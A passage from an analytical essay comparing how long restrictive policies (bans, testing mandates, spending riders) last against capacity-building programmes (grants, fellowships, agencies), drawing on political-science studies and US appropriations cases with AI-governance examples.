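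Companies still had to submit products for review and couldn't sell freely to seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. These remaining restrictions probably cost the industry much less than the ones it had defeated.

### When a programme gains no defenders

Many capacity-building programmes are too small or too thinly spread to gain the support that Social Security has. Patashnik and Zelizer cite Model Cities, a 1960s programme intended to concentrate aid on a dozen poor cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 districts eligible without increasing the total funding. No group received enough to fight for the programme, and Congress folded it into another fund a few years later. An AI training fund could fail in the same way. Divided equally among all 435 districts, $50 million a year would give each about $115,000, perhaps enough to pay one instructor.

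Delayed benefits cause similar trouble. Workers began paying Social Security taxes in 1937, but the original law delayed pensions until 1942. Congress had to bring the date forward to 1940 and increase the payments before the programme was secure. Even large benefits may not protect a programme if the recipients also pay for them. In 1988 Congress added drug coverage to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and charged the richest recipients up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

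A public testing institute is in a weaker position than any of these, because it may never acquire people willing to defend its budget. When it prevents an accident, nobody knows whom it saved. It has few staff, and the companies whose models they test may offer them better pay. Developers might find the institute useful, but they can test their own models.

Training programmes can disappear too. The Civilian Conservation Corps, which gave work to unemployed young people from 1933, had only temporary management and funding. Politicians saw no need for it once the war had absorbed its recruits. In the same Niskanen Center interview, the researcher Stuart Kasdin said that programmes with annual funding ended sooner than those with permanent funding or support through the tax code, and that grants and science programmes were also relatively short-lived. AI fellowships are often science grants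 with annual funding, so they have all three disadvantages. Kasdin compared programmes only with one another, so his results don't show whether bans last longer.

Restrictions can also create their own defenders, as tradeable emissions permits do. Wansley (2015) recommends this strategy for some regulations that powerful interests oppose. If Congress repealed a law requiring outside tests of every advanced AI model, the companies selling those tests would lose business, so they might defend the law more persistently than the public it protects would.

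### Conditions that favour each side

Funded programmes are more likely to outlast restrictions when the money is substantial, arrives early and goes to organisations that will still be there for the next budget. Their advantage grows when a restriction is expensive for a few firms and an agency or president can loosen it without Congress. So a large AI research grant to established universities might well outlast a costly testing regulation.

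A statutory ban is more likely to outlast a small testing institute that needs new money every year. The ban would be safer still if the people it protected knew that it protected them, or if some companies profited from it. When neither a programme nor a ban has committed supporters, the ban probably lasts longer because it stays in force unless it is repealed.

Comparing provisions of the same kind would show how much feedback matters. Grants that need annual renewal should last longer when they go to a few large recipients than when the same money is split among many small ones. Permanent bans that burden a few organised firms should weaken sooner than those whose burden is widely shared. If researchers found neither pattern, the case for feedback would be much weaker.

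Age alone is less informative. Patashnik says that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, which he thinks fits the theory because supporters take time to organise. But the same pattern can appear without any feedback, as in the earlier example of fragile and robust provisions.

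## What studies of repeal and termination have found

Political scientists have tracked how long agencies, spending programmes, state laws, federal statutes, executive orders and regulations last. Many survive for decades, including programmes that depend on annual budgets. But nobody sorted the cases into restrictive and capacity-building provisions, so their findings can't show which kind lasts longer. They do show roughly how large the risks of repeal or termination are. They also point to loss of interest as an explanation, which has little to do with gridlock or policy feedback.

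### Agencies and spending programmes

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) compared US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. The two lists contained 421 different agencies, 27 of which had disappeared by 1973.

Of the 175 agencies on the first list, 27 (15%) had disappeared by the second list 50 years later, a death rate of about 0.3% a year. Dividing the 27 by all 421 agencies gives about 6% for the whole period, which is too low because 246 of the 421 appear only on the second list and could not have been counted as dead.

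Even 15% probably understates the risk to a new agency. An agency that Congress created in 1935 and abolished in 1945 would be on neither list. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed agencies from their creation and found that 62% of those set up since 1946 had ended by 1997. The missing short-lived agencies may not explain the whole gap between the two figures, because the two researchers also chose their agencies differently. Still, Lewis's figure is probably the better guide for a new AI testing institute, because many of the agencies on the 1923 list had already survived their early years.

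An agency can outlive most of the programmes it runs. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked 2,059 US assistance programmes, which provide support such as grants, loans and training, between 1971 and 2003. Of these, 197 ended, or just under 10%. That figure understates how many programmes eventually end, because many were only a few years old when the data stopped. Allowing for age, a programme had about a 1% chance a year of ending during its first decade, and about 15% of programmes ended within 20 years.

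Those two rounded figures imply that the risk fell with age. At a hazard of 1% a year, about 90% of programmes survive ten years. For 85% to survive twenty, the hazard in the second decade must have been about 0.6% a year. The risk may have fallen because supporters organised over time, or because the weakest programmes ended first.

Either way, these programmes were much more likely to survive than the invented programme in the earlier example, which had a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Many of the real programmes also depended on annual spending laws. If bans do outlast programmes like these, the difference can't be very large in the first twenty years, because few of the programmes ended in that time. Even if no ban were ever repealed, the survival rate for bans would be only 15 percentage points higher.

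The main qualification is that Congress restructured many more programmes than it ended. Berry and his co-authors counted restructuring separately from termination, so a programme could lose its original purpose without being counted as terminated. For example, if Congress merged a scheme for training AI safety engineers into a general science education fund, the money might continue while the safety training stopped.

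The study focused mainly on party turnover, and found that a programme was more likely to end when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted away from what it was when the programme was created. A programme's risk of ending therefore depends on elections as well as on its age.

The size of such an effect is easy to misread. In a typical hazard model, when a variable rises by *x*, its coefficient *β* multiplies the yearly hazard of termination by e^(*βx*). Suppose the variable is the share of all seats that the enacting party has lost, measured from 0 to 1, and the coefficient is 3 (an invented figure). If the party loses a tenth of the seats, *x* is 0.1 and the hazard rises by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35. A 1% hazard becomes 1.35%, and ten-year survival falls from about 90% to 87%. Someone who mistook one unit for one bad election would multiply by e^3 instead and conclude that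 the programme had a 20% chance of being terminated each year.

### Close referendums

A more basic limitation of survival rates is that they don't show what would have happened without the original decision. Suppose a state bans police use of facial recognition in 2026 and the ban is still in force in 2066. If the state would otherwise have passed the same ban in 2028, the 2026 vote made only two years' difference.

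Freitas-Groff (2023), in *Persistence in Policy*, tried to measure the difference a vote makes. He collected more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900 with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. He then checked whether each policy, or a version of it, was in force in later years.

This method is called a regression discontinuity design. A state where 50.5% of voters support a ban is probably very similar to one where 49.5% do, since bad weather or a slightly better campaign could have changed either result, but only the first state gets the ban. If states that narrowly passed a policy are much more likely to have it decades later than states that narrowly rejected it, the vote itself is the most likely reason. Comparing policies that won 70% of the vote with policies that won 30% would be much less informative, because the popular ones would have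 been more likely to become law anyway.

Policies that narrowly passed were about 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation 20, 40 and 100 years later than policies that narrowly failed, according to a short Stanford IRISS profile of Zach Freitas-Groff's dissertation. After a century, just under 80% of those that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. So roughly half of the policies that passed and survived would probably have been law by then even if they had lost the original vote.

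Many of the defeated policies passed within a few years or decades, and after that the gap hardly changed. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method on local votes about land conservation and found one way that defeated measures catch up. Municipalities where a measure barely failed went on to hold about 0.5 more referendums. A narrow defeat may therefore only delay a spending measure if its supporters are willing to keep putting it to a vote.

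Freitas-Groff found very similar persistence across policy topics and across policies of the left and the right. Important policies lasted about as well as minor ones, whether he judged importance himself or used official estimates of the effect on the state's budget. The similarity across topics is mild evidence against a large difference in durability between restrictions and programmes, because if bans lasted much longer than spending, policies should last longer in topics with more bans. But topics such as education and the environment contain both, so averaging by topic could easily hide a moderate difference.

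Taxes were a partial exception. When a tax narrowly failed, a weaker version often passed later, so the effect of the first vote may eventually disappear. A smaller sample of bills in Congress showed some of the same pattern. Freitas-Groff suggests that persistence is weaker when legislators have more room to negotiate. Those who can't agree on a 3% tax may agree on 2%, but compromise is harder on whether to allow capital punishment.

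By this reasoning, funded programmes might behave more like taxes, since a legislature can always offer half the money. But many restrictions are adjustable too. A duty to test AI models, for example, usually applies only above some threshold of size or ability, which legislators can bargain over. A simple prohibition and a testing duty might therefore persist for different reasons, though both are restrictions.

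The century-long figure needs some care because it can come only from votes held in roughly the first quarter of the twentieth century, when governments regulated different things. The study also measures only legal survival, allowing for amended versions.

### Why people stop trying to change a policy

Freitas-Groff favors the explanation that political interest tends to return to normal after the vote. An issue usually reaches the ballot when people are unusually interested in it. Afterwards, few people are still trying to change the policy, so the result stands, whichever side won.

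Suppose a state requires 100,000 signatures to hold a referendum on banning facial recognition, and in a normal year only 20,000 people would sign. The referendum can take place only in an exceptional year, perhaps after a wrongful arrest. Two years later, the number willing to sign is probably back near 20,000. Opponents will then struggle to get a repeal onto the ballot if the ban passed, and supporters will struggle to get another vote if it failed. The number of willing signers can fall without anyone changing their mind about the ban, and the result may stand even if voters have come to prefer the other outcome.

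Unlike gridlock or policy feedback, declining attention can protect a policy that is easy to change and that nobody much likes.

The evidence against the other two explanations is suggestive. States differ in how difficult they make it to put a measure on the ballot. If these obstacles were the main cause of persistence, policies should have lasted longer in states with stricter rules, but Freitas-Groff found little difference. He also found no evidence that policies changed voters' minds or built their own support over time.

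Feedback could still protect some policies despite that last result. Social Security pays a large income to millions of people, while many referendums concern matters that give nobody a comparable reason to organise. An average over 800 policies could also hide a few with devoted beneficiaries. But the result does suggest that feedback this strong is unusual, and that someone designing an AI fellowship shouldn't assume the fellows will save it from termination.

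If declining attention explains why policies last, they should last less well when people stay interested. Freitas-Groff found some support for this, as persistence was weaker for policies that directly affected more people and for those that had received more news coverage before the election cycle. The effect wasn't large, but it is a reason to doubt that a famous AI law would last as long as an average state referendum. AI gets a great deal of news coverage, and companies affected by a rule have staff whose job is to keep paying attention to it.

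Whether a restriction or programme lasts depends on what happens when attention fades. A ban without an end date continues, and so may a programme that Congress renews in a large package. A small programme that someone must remember to include is at greater risk. Fading attention should also help a programme that has become wasteful, or a ban that has become pointless, to survive, because the people who could end it are busy with other things.

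### Laws that Congress amends

Repeal may not be the most important way that major statutes change. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied whether later Congresses amended significant laws. They treat a law as enduring for as long as its original bargain is intact, and they count an amendment as a change whether it strengthens or weakens the law.

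One study found that laws were less durable when diverse coalitions had written them. Divided government at the time of enactment and ideological disagreement between the House and Senate both affected the chance of later amendment. The study's explanation is that a strong, unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from change. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected durability.

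This seems to contradict the common advice that a law needs support from both parties to last. The two are partly compatible, because a law that both parties dislike parts of may be amended often but still be safe from repeal. If an AI safety law required developers to test for cyberattack risks, and Congress later added biological risks, Maltzman and Shipan would count that as a change to the original agreement, even though the law's supporters would welcome it.

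They also argue that Congress is more likely to revisit complex laws, because legislators are less certain how those laws will work. That would apply to most AI laws, restrictive or not. A restriction such as a technical testing standard would probably need more revision than a scholarship fund, so a study of amendments might make it look fragile even if Congress never considered abandoning it.

### Executive orders

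A president can undo an executive order alone, so one might expect presidents to clear away most of their predecessors' orders. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on changes to these orders, has figures for the orders that presidents issued between 1949 and 2013. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered 50% of them in some way. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%. (These add up to more than 50% because presidents altered some orders in more than one way.)

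Half the orders therefore stayed unchanged, though they would have been easy to change. New presidents are fairly selective about which orders they revoke. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017.

Politics explains some of this restraint. Presidents were less likely to alter an order when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or when they were unpopular with the public. These constraints mattered most for large changes, such as revoking an order or changing one that was far from the president's own views. An order that is legally easy to revoke may still be politically risky to revoke if Congress can retaliate by cutting a budget or holding hearings.

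Other orders survive because they no longer matter. In 1986 President Reagan used a single order to revoke more than 360 others, which the White House described as obsolete or inactive. A researcher who counted revocations would treat these orders as surviving until 1986 and then record more than 360 terminations that year, even though most of the orders had stopped having any effect long before. Both errors would affect a comparison between bans and programmes if one kind becomes obsolete faster than the other.

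In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) argues that presidents facing an opposing Congress issue more moderate executive orders, which their successors have less reason to revoke. Orders issued under divided government should therefore last longer. Maltzman and Shipan found the reverse for statutes. This may be because a president can write a cautious order without negotiating its text, while a statute has to combine the demands of people who disagree. The difference may also arise because one study measured revocation and the other measured amendment.

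The same political conditions could make an AI provision more or less durable, depending on whether it is in a statute or an executive order. Comparing bans in statutes with training programmes in executive orders would therefore confuse the effect of the legal instrument with the effect of the content.

### Regulations that courts have approved

Some of the strongest claims about instability concern agency regulations. Until 2024, the *Chevron* doctrine required US courts to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, it argued that the doctrine let agencies change position as often as they liked, so that nobody could rely on the law.

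Bressman and Stack (2025), in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*, tested whether agencies change their reading of a statute when they are free to do so. They looked for every decision between 2004 and 2024 in which the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to regulations, had found a statute ambiguous and accepted the reading in an agency's rule. After such a decision, an agency knew it could adopt a different reading later, so if agencies were eager to switch, one would expect them to do so with these rules. The period covered four presidencies, with several changes of party.

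They found 96 such decisions and only three reversals.

- In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission reclassified broadband so that it could require internet providers to treat all traffic equally. This reversed its position of 2018, and another appeals court later struck the new rule down.
- In 2010 the Labor Department dropped a 2003 reading that had required more union bodies to file financial reports.
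- In 2019 the Education Department rescinded a rule that judged career courses partly by whether graduates could repay their student loans. It reinstated the rule in 2023.

Two of these reversals removed a restriction and one imposed a restriction. Three cases are far too few to show whether agencies find it easier to loosen rules or to tighten them. The third does show that a reversal need not be permanent, as a researcher who stopped looking in 2022 would have recorded the career-course rule as ended.

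The low number depends heavily on the definition of a reversal. Bressman and Stack count one only when the agency adopts a reading of the statute that is wholly inconsistent with the old one. In one example they discuss, the US Fish and Wildlife Service removed the grey wolf from the endangered list in some states, then across most of the country in 2020, and put it back in most states in 2023 after a court order. A rancher would have seen a restriction end and come back, but none of these changes counts as a reversal because the agency never changed its view of what the statute allowed.

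The definition suits the study's question, which is how agencies interpret statutes, but it is much less suitable for measuring how long a restriction lasts. If an agency required safety tests for AI models, won in court, and then exempted 90% of developers because new evidence suggested that their models were harmless, this probably wouldn't count as a reversal, because the agency's legal reading would be unchanged. A five-year delay in the starting date probably wouldn't count either. The study also excludes changes that a new statute or court ruling required, so it wasn't designed to capture rules that Congress overturned.

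Agencies amended most of the rules in the sample in some way. Bressman and Stack cite earlier work by Wagner and colleagues, who followed 183 original rules on the environment, workplace safety and communications over several decades. Agencies revised these rules 462 times, or about 2.5 times each. Two-thirds of the revisions used procedures meant for small corrections and uncontroversial changes. The other third went through public notice and comment, an average of a little under one substantial revision per rule.

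The sample also favours a finding that rules last. It includes only rules that survived a legal challenge, which leaves out those that agencies abandoned before a court could decide. Rules upheld near the end of the period had little time to change. The paper notes that President Trump has sought many more repeals in his second term, and it offers its results as a baseline for judging what happens next.

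### Why the results can't be ranked

Placed together, the main results look as if they could answer the question about restrictions and programmes.

| Work | What it followed | What counted as an ending or change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Federal agencies in 1923 and 1973 | Disappearance between two lists | 27 of 421, or 27 of the 175 at risk |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Assistance programmes, 1971–2003 | Death, counted separately from restructuring | About 15% dead within 20 years |
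| Freitas-Groff | State policies in close referendums since 1900 | No version of the policy in force | Just under 80% of narrow winners in force after 100 years |
| Maltzman and Shipan | Significant federal laws | Amendment in either direction | Laws from unified coalitions lasted longer |
| *Between Two Fires* | Executive orders, 1949–2013 | Revocation, amendment or supersession | 50% altered, 31% revoked |
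| Bressman and Stack | Court-approved regulations, 2004–2024 | A wholly inconsistent reading of the statute | Three reversals in 96 decisions |

If just under 80% of the measures that narrowly won referendums are in force after a century, their average hazard is a little over 0.2% a year, about a fifth of the rate for assistance programmes in their first decade. This does not establish that rules last five times as well as grants, because the first figure is an average over a century and the second covers only a first decade.

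The referendums Freitas-Groff studied included taxes and spending as well as rules. Averaging the risk of repeal over a century understates the risk in the first ten years, when policies tend to be most vulnerable. Freitas-Groff also counted a policy as surviving if a version of it was in force, so he could have missed a policy's disappearance if it returned before his next check.

Studies can disagree about whether a policy lasted simply because they define survival differently. Suppose Congress creates an office to test AI models and, after eight years, moves its staff into a larger agency with a broader mission and a smaller testing budget. Kaufman might count the office as surviving if it kept a separate identity. Berry and his co-authors would probably call the programme restructured. Maltzman and Shipan would count the law as changed, and Freitas-Groff would count a version of the policy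 as still in force. If the office had also issued a testing rule, Bressman and Stack would consider only whether anyone had contradicted its reading of the statute.

The samples also differ in what had already happened to the cases. One study included only regulations that courts had upheld, another included only close referendums, and Kaufman's first list included only agencies that existed in 1923. Each requirement is reasonable, but each selects cases with a different chance of surviving.

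### What a direct comparison would need

No study appears to directly compare the survival of restrictive and spending provisions. In the closest research, which covers executive orders issued between 1937 and 2021, orders with immediate consequences for government property or personnel were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked than other orders, likely because revoking them achieves less. If a president stops building a border wall, for example, the finished sections remain. Some capacity-building is similarly hard to undo, since engineers keep their skills after a training program is repealed. But these orders also include ones that sell land or declassify documents, so they don't match the distinction between restricting and building capacity.

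A better dataset would consist of individual provisions from laws that both restrict a technology and build capacity. If one statute bans a use of AI and also funds a fellowship, the same Congress passed both provisions in the same year and political climate. Comparing provisions within the same statute would remove many of the differences that make the existing studies hard to combine.

Researchers would need to record at the start whether each provision is a restriction or builds capacity, who pays, how concentrated the costs and benefits are, and whether it lapses without renewal. They should do this without knowing what happened later, because knowing that a programme ended could lead them to describe it as one that never had much support. Then they would check every year whether the provision was in legal force, had money, had staff or enforcement, and was still having its intended effect.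 They shouldn't count a provision as ended if its authorisation expired but its funding continued. Repeal, lapse, merger, weakening and strengthening would each need a separate code.

A simple model for the yearly hazard would be

*h* = *h*ₛ(*t*) × e^(*βR* + *γL* + *δRL*)

Here *h*ₛ(*t*) is the underlying hazard for provisions of age *t* in statute *s*. *R* is 1 for a restriction and 0 for a capacity-building provision, and *L* is 1 if the provision lapses unless renewed and 0 if it continues by default. The hazard for restrictions divided by the hazard for capacity-building provisions is e^*β* among provisions that continue by default and e^(*β* + *δ*) among those that need renewal.

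If restrictions last longer only because of their defaults, both ratios should be close to 1, and e^*γ* should be well above 1. If restrictions are durable in themselves, both ratios should be below 1. If public money creates strong defenders, both ratios might be above 1.

The study would have to be fairly large because provisions rarely end. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the hazard at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 65 terminations. With hazards of 1% and 2% a year and equal numbers of each kind of provision, that means following roughly 250 provisions for 20 years. If the true difference were only 25%, they would need about 630 terminations and more than 3,000 provisions. In practice, they would need even more, because provisions in the same statute often end together. Separating the effect of defaults would require a larger sample still.

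It might take less work to start with the referendums that Freitas-Groff has already collected. Someone could classify each policy as restrictive, capacity-building or neither, and see whether a narrow win makes more lasting difference for one kind than for the other. Suppose the 800 policies divided evenly between restrictive and capacity-building, with survival rates near 80% for winners and 40% for losers. A simple comparison could then reliably detect a difference of about 18 percentage points in the effect of winning. It would probably miss a difference of five points, and many of the policies would fit neither category. But it could test the claim that restrictions last much longer.

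## Bans and programmes that both had to be renewed

US spending laws allow a rough test of the simplest explanation for durable bans, which is that they last only because laws continue by default. If that is right, restrictions that need renewal should lapse about as often as programmes that need renewal. Congress puts both into its annual spending acts. A programme gets money for one year, and a limitation rider forbids some use of money for the same year.

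A rider usually begins "None of the funds made available in this Act may be used". An official who spends those funds on the forbidden work breaks the law, but the rider doesn't make the work itself a crime, so a scientist with private money can generally continue. The burden falls mainly on agencies and on the people who need their grants or permits.

### Riders that Congress has repeated for years

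The Dickey-Wicker Amendment first became law in January 1996 as part of a temporary spending act. It bars the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, from paying for the creation of human embryos for research. It also bars funding for research that destroys embryos or knowingly exposes them to more risk than the rules allow for fetuses in the womb. Congress has renewed it in nearly the same words ever since.

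The most serious challenge came in court. Scientists usually obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying an embryo, but a laboratory can keep the cells growing for years without destroying another one. Officials had concluded that the rider allowed federal money for work on existing cells, provided someone else had paid to obtain them. After President Obama expanded this funding in 2009, a federal judge ruled that the funding clearly violated the rider and ordered a halt. In April 2011 an appeals court decided by two votes to one that the rider was ambiguous and that the officials' reading was reasonable. The rider remained in force, but it blocks much less research than it would under the judge's reading.

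Both the House and Senate versions of the 2026 health spending bill kept the rider, according to ERLC's *FY2026 Appropriations Section by Section* (2025). The ERLC is the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention and supports the restriction.

The Wolf Amendment, which dates from April 2011, stops NASA from using federal money to work directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies. It originally covered the White House science office too, and that office met Chinese officials within weeks. The Justice Department argued that Congress couldn't limit the president's diplomacy this way, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that the meetings had broken the law. Later versions allow an exception if NASA consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that the work won't pass on sensitive technology.

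Two years later NASA applied the rider too broadly and excluded Chinese scientists from a conference on distant planets. It reversed the decision after Representative Frank Wolf, the rider's sponsor, objected that his amendment covered only direct dealings between the two countries. Congress has kept renewing the rider since Wolf left in January 2015.

A third restriction concerns heritable embryo editing, changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants could inherit. Since December 2015 a rider has prevented the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from accepting applications for clinical trials that use such embryos. Running such a trial without the FDA's permission is illegal, so the rider stops private companies as well as government laboratories. In May 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of a draft bill, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later.

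The clause was section 734 of the agriculture and FDA package for 2026, and it has the same number in the 2027 bill that the House passed on 4 June 2026. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), in *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, describe it as a possible step towards tighter limits. They specialise in FDA law, yet their description would suit a new provision better than one Congress had been repeating for ten years, which suggests that a restriction can last a decade without becoming well known.

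Riders also survive when Congress fails to finish its budget on time. The temporary law for early fiscal year 2026 funded agencies "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's acts. This wording carried the old riders forward without naming them. Health programmes ran on these terms until the end of January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. A brief funding gap followed until a full-year act was passed on 3 February. Temporary laws normally use the same wording, so the riders should also be in force under the temporary law that runs to 11 December 2026.

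Even a complete funding gap does little to weaken a rider's effect. If an agency has no money for embryo research, it hardly matters that the ban on spending has lapsed too. A training programme without funding, however, may have to delay its courses or lose its staff.

New riders are harder to enact than existing ones are to renew. *Democrats Eliminate Dozens of Poison Pill Rider from Defense, Labor-HHS, Transportation-Housing Appropriations*, from the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, gives a partisan account of the 2026 negotiations, in which Democrats removed dozens of proposed riders, including one to eliminate research on preventing gun violence. Because most of the fight was over additions, the account is weak evidence about how often Congress drops existing riders.

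### Restrictions that Congress let lapse

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons, along with magazines holding more than ten rounds. People could keep the ones they already owned. The law had a ten-year sunset clause and required the attorney general to study its effect on violent crime and drug trafficking in the meantime.

In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew the ban for another ten years. Supporters had attached the renewal to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's original backers then turned against it, and it failed 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban ended that September. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) contrast the failed attempts to bring the ban back with the successful renewal of many tax cuts. They raise the possibility that conservative lawmakers are better than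 liberal ones at getting temporary laws renewed.

This case is unusually good evidence that defaults matter. If the ban had been permanent, opponents would have needed a majority in both houses to repeal it, and they had only 47 votes in the Senate, so the ban would have survived 2004 with the same senators holding the same opinions. But a permanent ban might never have passed, since an earlier version got through the House by only two votes.

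Riders can lapse too. From 1981 Congress used riders to the Interior Department's annual spending act to stop the department from leasing parts of the US coast for oil and gas drilling, and the riders eventually covered most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts. In the summer of 2008 petrol passed $4 a gallon. President George W. Bush withdrew a separate presidential ban in July, and in September Congress left the riders out of its temporary spending law.

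By 2007, the drilling riders had been renewed for more than 25 years, about as long as Dickey-Wicker had been by the early 2020s. But the drilling riders had richer opponents, and the sudden rise in petrol prices gave ordinary voters a reason to side with those opponents.

### A closed office and a protected share

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 to advise it on scientific and technical questions. Over about two decades, the office's staff produced some 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to computer security. By the mid-1990s, the office cost about $22 million a year.

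Republicans won both houses of Congress in the 1994 elections, having promised to cut Congress's own costs. At one point in 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version of the Office of Technology Assessment, but the Senate wouldn't agree, and the final spending act provided only enough money to close it. The office shut at the end of that September. Congress did not repeal the 1972 statute that created the office, so later supporters needed only an appropriation to reopen it. The House rejected one attempt to fund it in 2018. The next year a House committee approved $6 million, but the final law did not include the money.

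As with the assault weapons ban, one house had voted to keep the office, but it ended anyway. It would have survived if its funding had continued until both houses agreed to stop it. The office therefore closed because it was not renewed, much like the ban, although its statute remained.

Some of the work continued at the Government Accountability Office, which began carrying out technology assessments in the 2000s and set up a larger team for them in 2019. Whether the capacity lasted therefore depends on whether it means any source of technical advice for Congress or only the office created in 1972.

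Ethics research in the US genome programme fared better. When the National Institutes of Health began preparing to map the human genome, James Watson, who led the effort, promised to spend part of the budget on studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The grants began in 1990 and received about 3% of the budget at first and 5% later. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. Grant recipients have studied questions such as who should see a person's genetic test results and whether insurers may use them. The ethics programme was still awarding grants more than thirty years after it began.

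A fixed share is harder to cut than a separate sum. If Congress gives the genome programme $600 million, at least $30 million must go to ethics research. A legislator who wants to eliminate that $30 million has to amend the 1993 statute or eliminate the entire $600 million genome budget. The office's $22 million was a separate budget line that Congress could remove with one vote.

The comparison is imperfect because the 5% rule is permanent and only the money needs annual renewal. Universities also receive the ethics grants, so they have a reason to defend them. The Office of Technology Assessment worked for legislators, and most of its outside admirers had no income to lose.

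### Expired programmes that still receive money

The genome case is one example of a programme that continued, but the Congressional Budget Office's annual count covers many more programmes. In its 2026 report, the office matched 512 of 1,447 expired authorisations to $494 billion of current funding. The lack of a match for the other 935, about 65%, doesn't show that those programmes have ended.

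The office's analysts can miss money when a spending act is worded differently from the authorisation. Suppose an authorisation for AI fellowships has expired and Congress gives the agency $800 million for "education". The agency may lawfully spend some of this on the fellowships, but the analysts cannot clearly link the money to the expired authorisation, so they record no funding.

The count can also miss money when authorisations overlap. The Congressional Budget Office counts authorisations, and one programme may have several. If one appropriation fits two expired authorisations, the office links it to only one, to avoid counting the money twice. The other may then look unfunded, even if both authorise the same grants.

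Differences in match rates suggest that the labels matter. In the 2024 figures, the analysts found money for 56% of expired authorisations under the subcommittee for labour, health and education, but for 12% under the one for energy and water. Energy programmes may well have ended more often, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Some of the 935 have surely ended. Others received less than Congress had authorised, or nothing, without anyone deciding to close them. But the programmes with matched money include some of the government's largest. CBO (2024) traced $119 billion for veterans' health care to an expired authorisation in a 1996 law, and almost $25 billion for NASA to expired authorisations in a 2017 law. That year, 24 laws accounted for 91% of the matched money. Veterans' hospitals and NASA were never likely to close because an authorisation expired, so their survival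 is a poor guide to what would happen to a small fellowship.

For a programme, losing its money matters much more than losing its authorisation. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting passed federal money to public radio and television stations. Its authorisation expired in 1996, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026). Congress kept funding it for almost three decades. In July 2025 it cancelled the money, using a procedure that senators can't filibuster, and in January 2026 the corporation voted to shut itself down. Opponents of a rider can't use that procedure against it, because a rider contains no money to cancel.

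The Small Business Innovation Research programme lapsed more recently. It requires the larger science agencies to spend at least 3.2% of their outside research budgets on awards to small firms. Its authorisation ran out at the end of September 2025, and some agencies stopped inviting new proposals. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports that, in the 2026 spending agreement, Congress asked NASA to keep meeting the 3.2% minimum "despite the current lapse". Congress could therefore keep part of the programme going without first renewing the authorisation.

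Spending committees can keep funding a programme after its authorisation has expired, but Congress can't use funding to keep a lapsed ban in force. Once the assault weapons ban had ended, no court could convict anyone for buying a newly made rifle that it had covered, however much money prosecutors had. An expiry date is therefore more dangerous for a ban on private conduct than for a programme.

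State governments have struggled to make expiry dates work even for their own agencies. Between 1976 and 1982, 36 states adopted sunset reviews, under which an agency would close unless legislators renewed it. Underhill and Ayres cite a 1990 survey that found twelve states had dropped these reviews. The reasons included cost, intense lobbying by groups with an interest in the agencies, and disappointment that so few agencies had closed.

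### Why some renewals are easy

Some of these measures took far more work to renew than others. A committee repeats a rider by copying a paragraph from last year's act, and because the rider needs no funding, it doesn't compete with anything else in the bill. Supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment had to find $22 million for it in a bill that the majority wanted to shrink. Supporters of the assault weapons ban needed a new law on one of the most divisive subjects in American politics.

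The table sorts the cases by whether the provision could continue as part of something larger.

| | Renewed as part of something larger | Needed its own bill or budget line |
|---|---|---|
| **Restriction** | Embryo research, NASA's work with China and embryo editing: continued. Offshore drilling: lapsed after more than 25 years | Assault weapons: lapsed after 10 years |
| **Programme** | Genome ethics research and NASA's small-business awards: continued | Office of Technology Assessment: closed after about two decades |

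In these few cases, the way Congress renewed a provision predicts its survival better than whether it was a restriction or a programme. This fits a broader version of the default argument. A rider legally expires every year, but in practice it continues unless someone works to remove it. The same is largely true of a programme that receives a fixed share of a popular budget.

The Wolf Amendment, which restricts NASA's cooperation with China, is in the same annual act as the agency's research money, so Congress renews both together. The House passed the 2026 package by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ. Few of those legislators are likely to have voted mainly on cooperation with China. The president had proposed removing all funding for the science education programmes covered by the bill, but Congress still gave NASA $143 million for education.

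A 1996 spending law allows a closer comparison, because it combined a restriction with a cut to a programme on the same subject. Congress told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention not to use its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". It also moved $2.6 million, the exact amount the agency had spent on firearms research the year before, to research on brain injuries. Congress kept renewing the restriction, even after its sponsor, the same Jay Dickey, publicly called for the research to resume. It did not dedicate money to firearms research again until the 2020 budget, which provided $25 million.

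The rider continued while the research programme went without funding for more than twenty years. This doesn't clearly show that restrictions last longer, because the same people wanted both the restriction and the cut. When the funding returned, Congress left the rider's text in place, so the restriction outlasted much of the effect its supporters had wanted.

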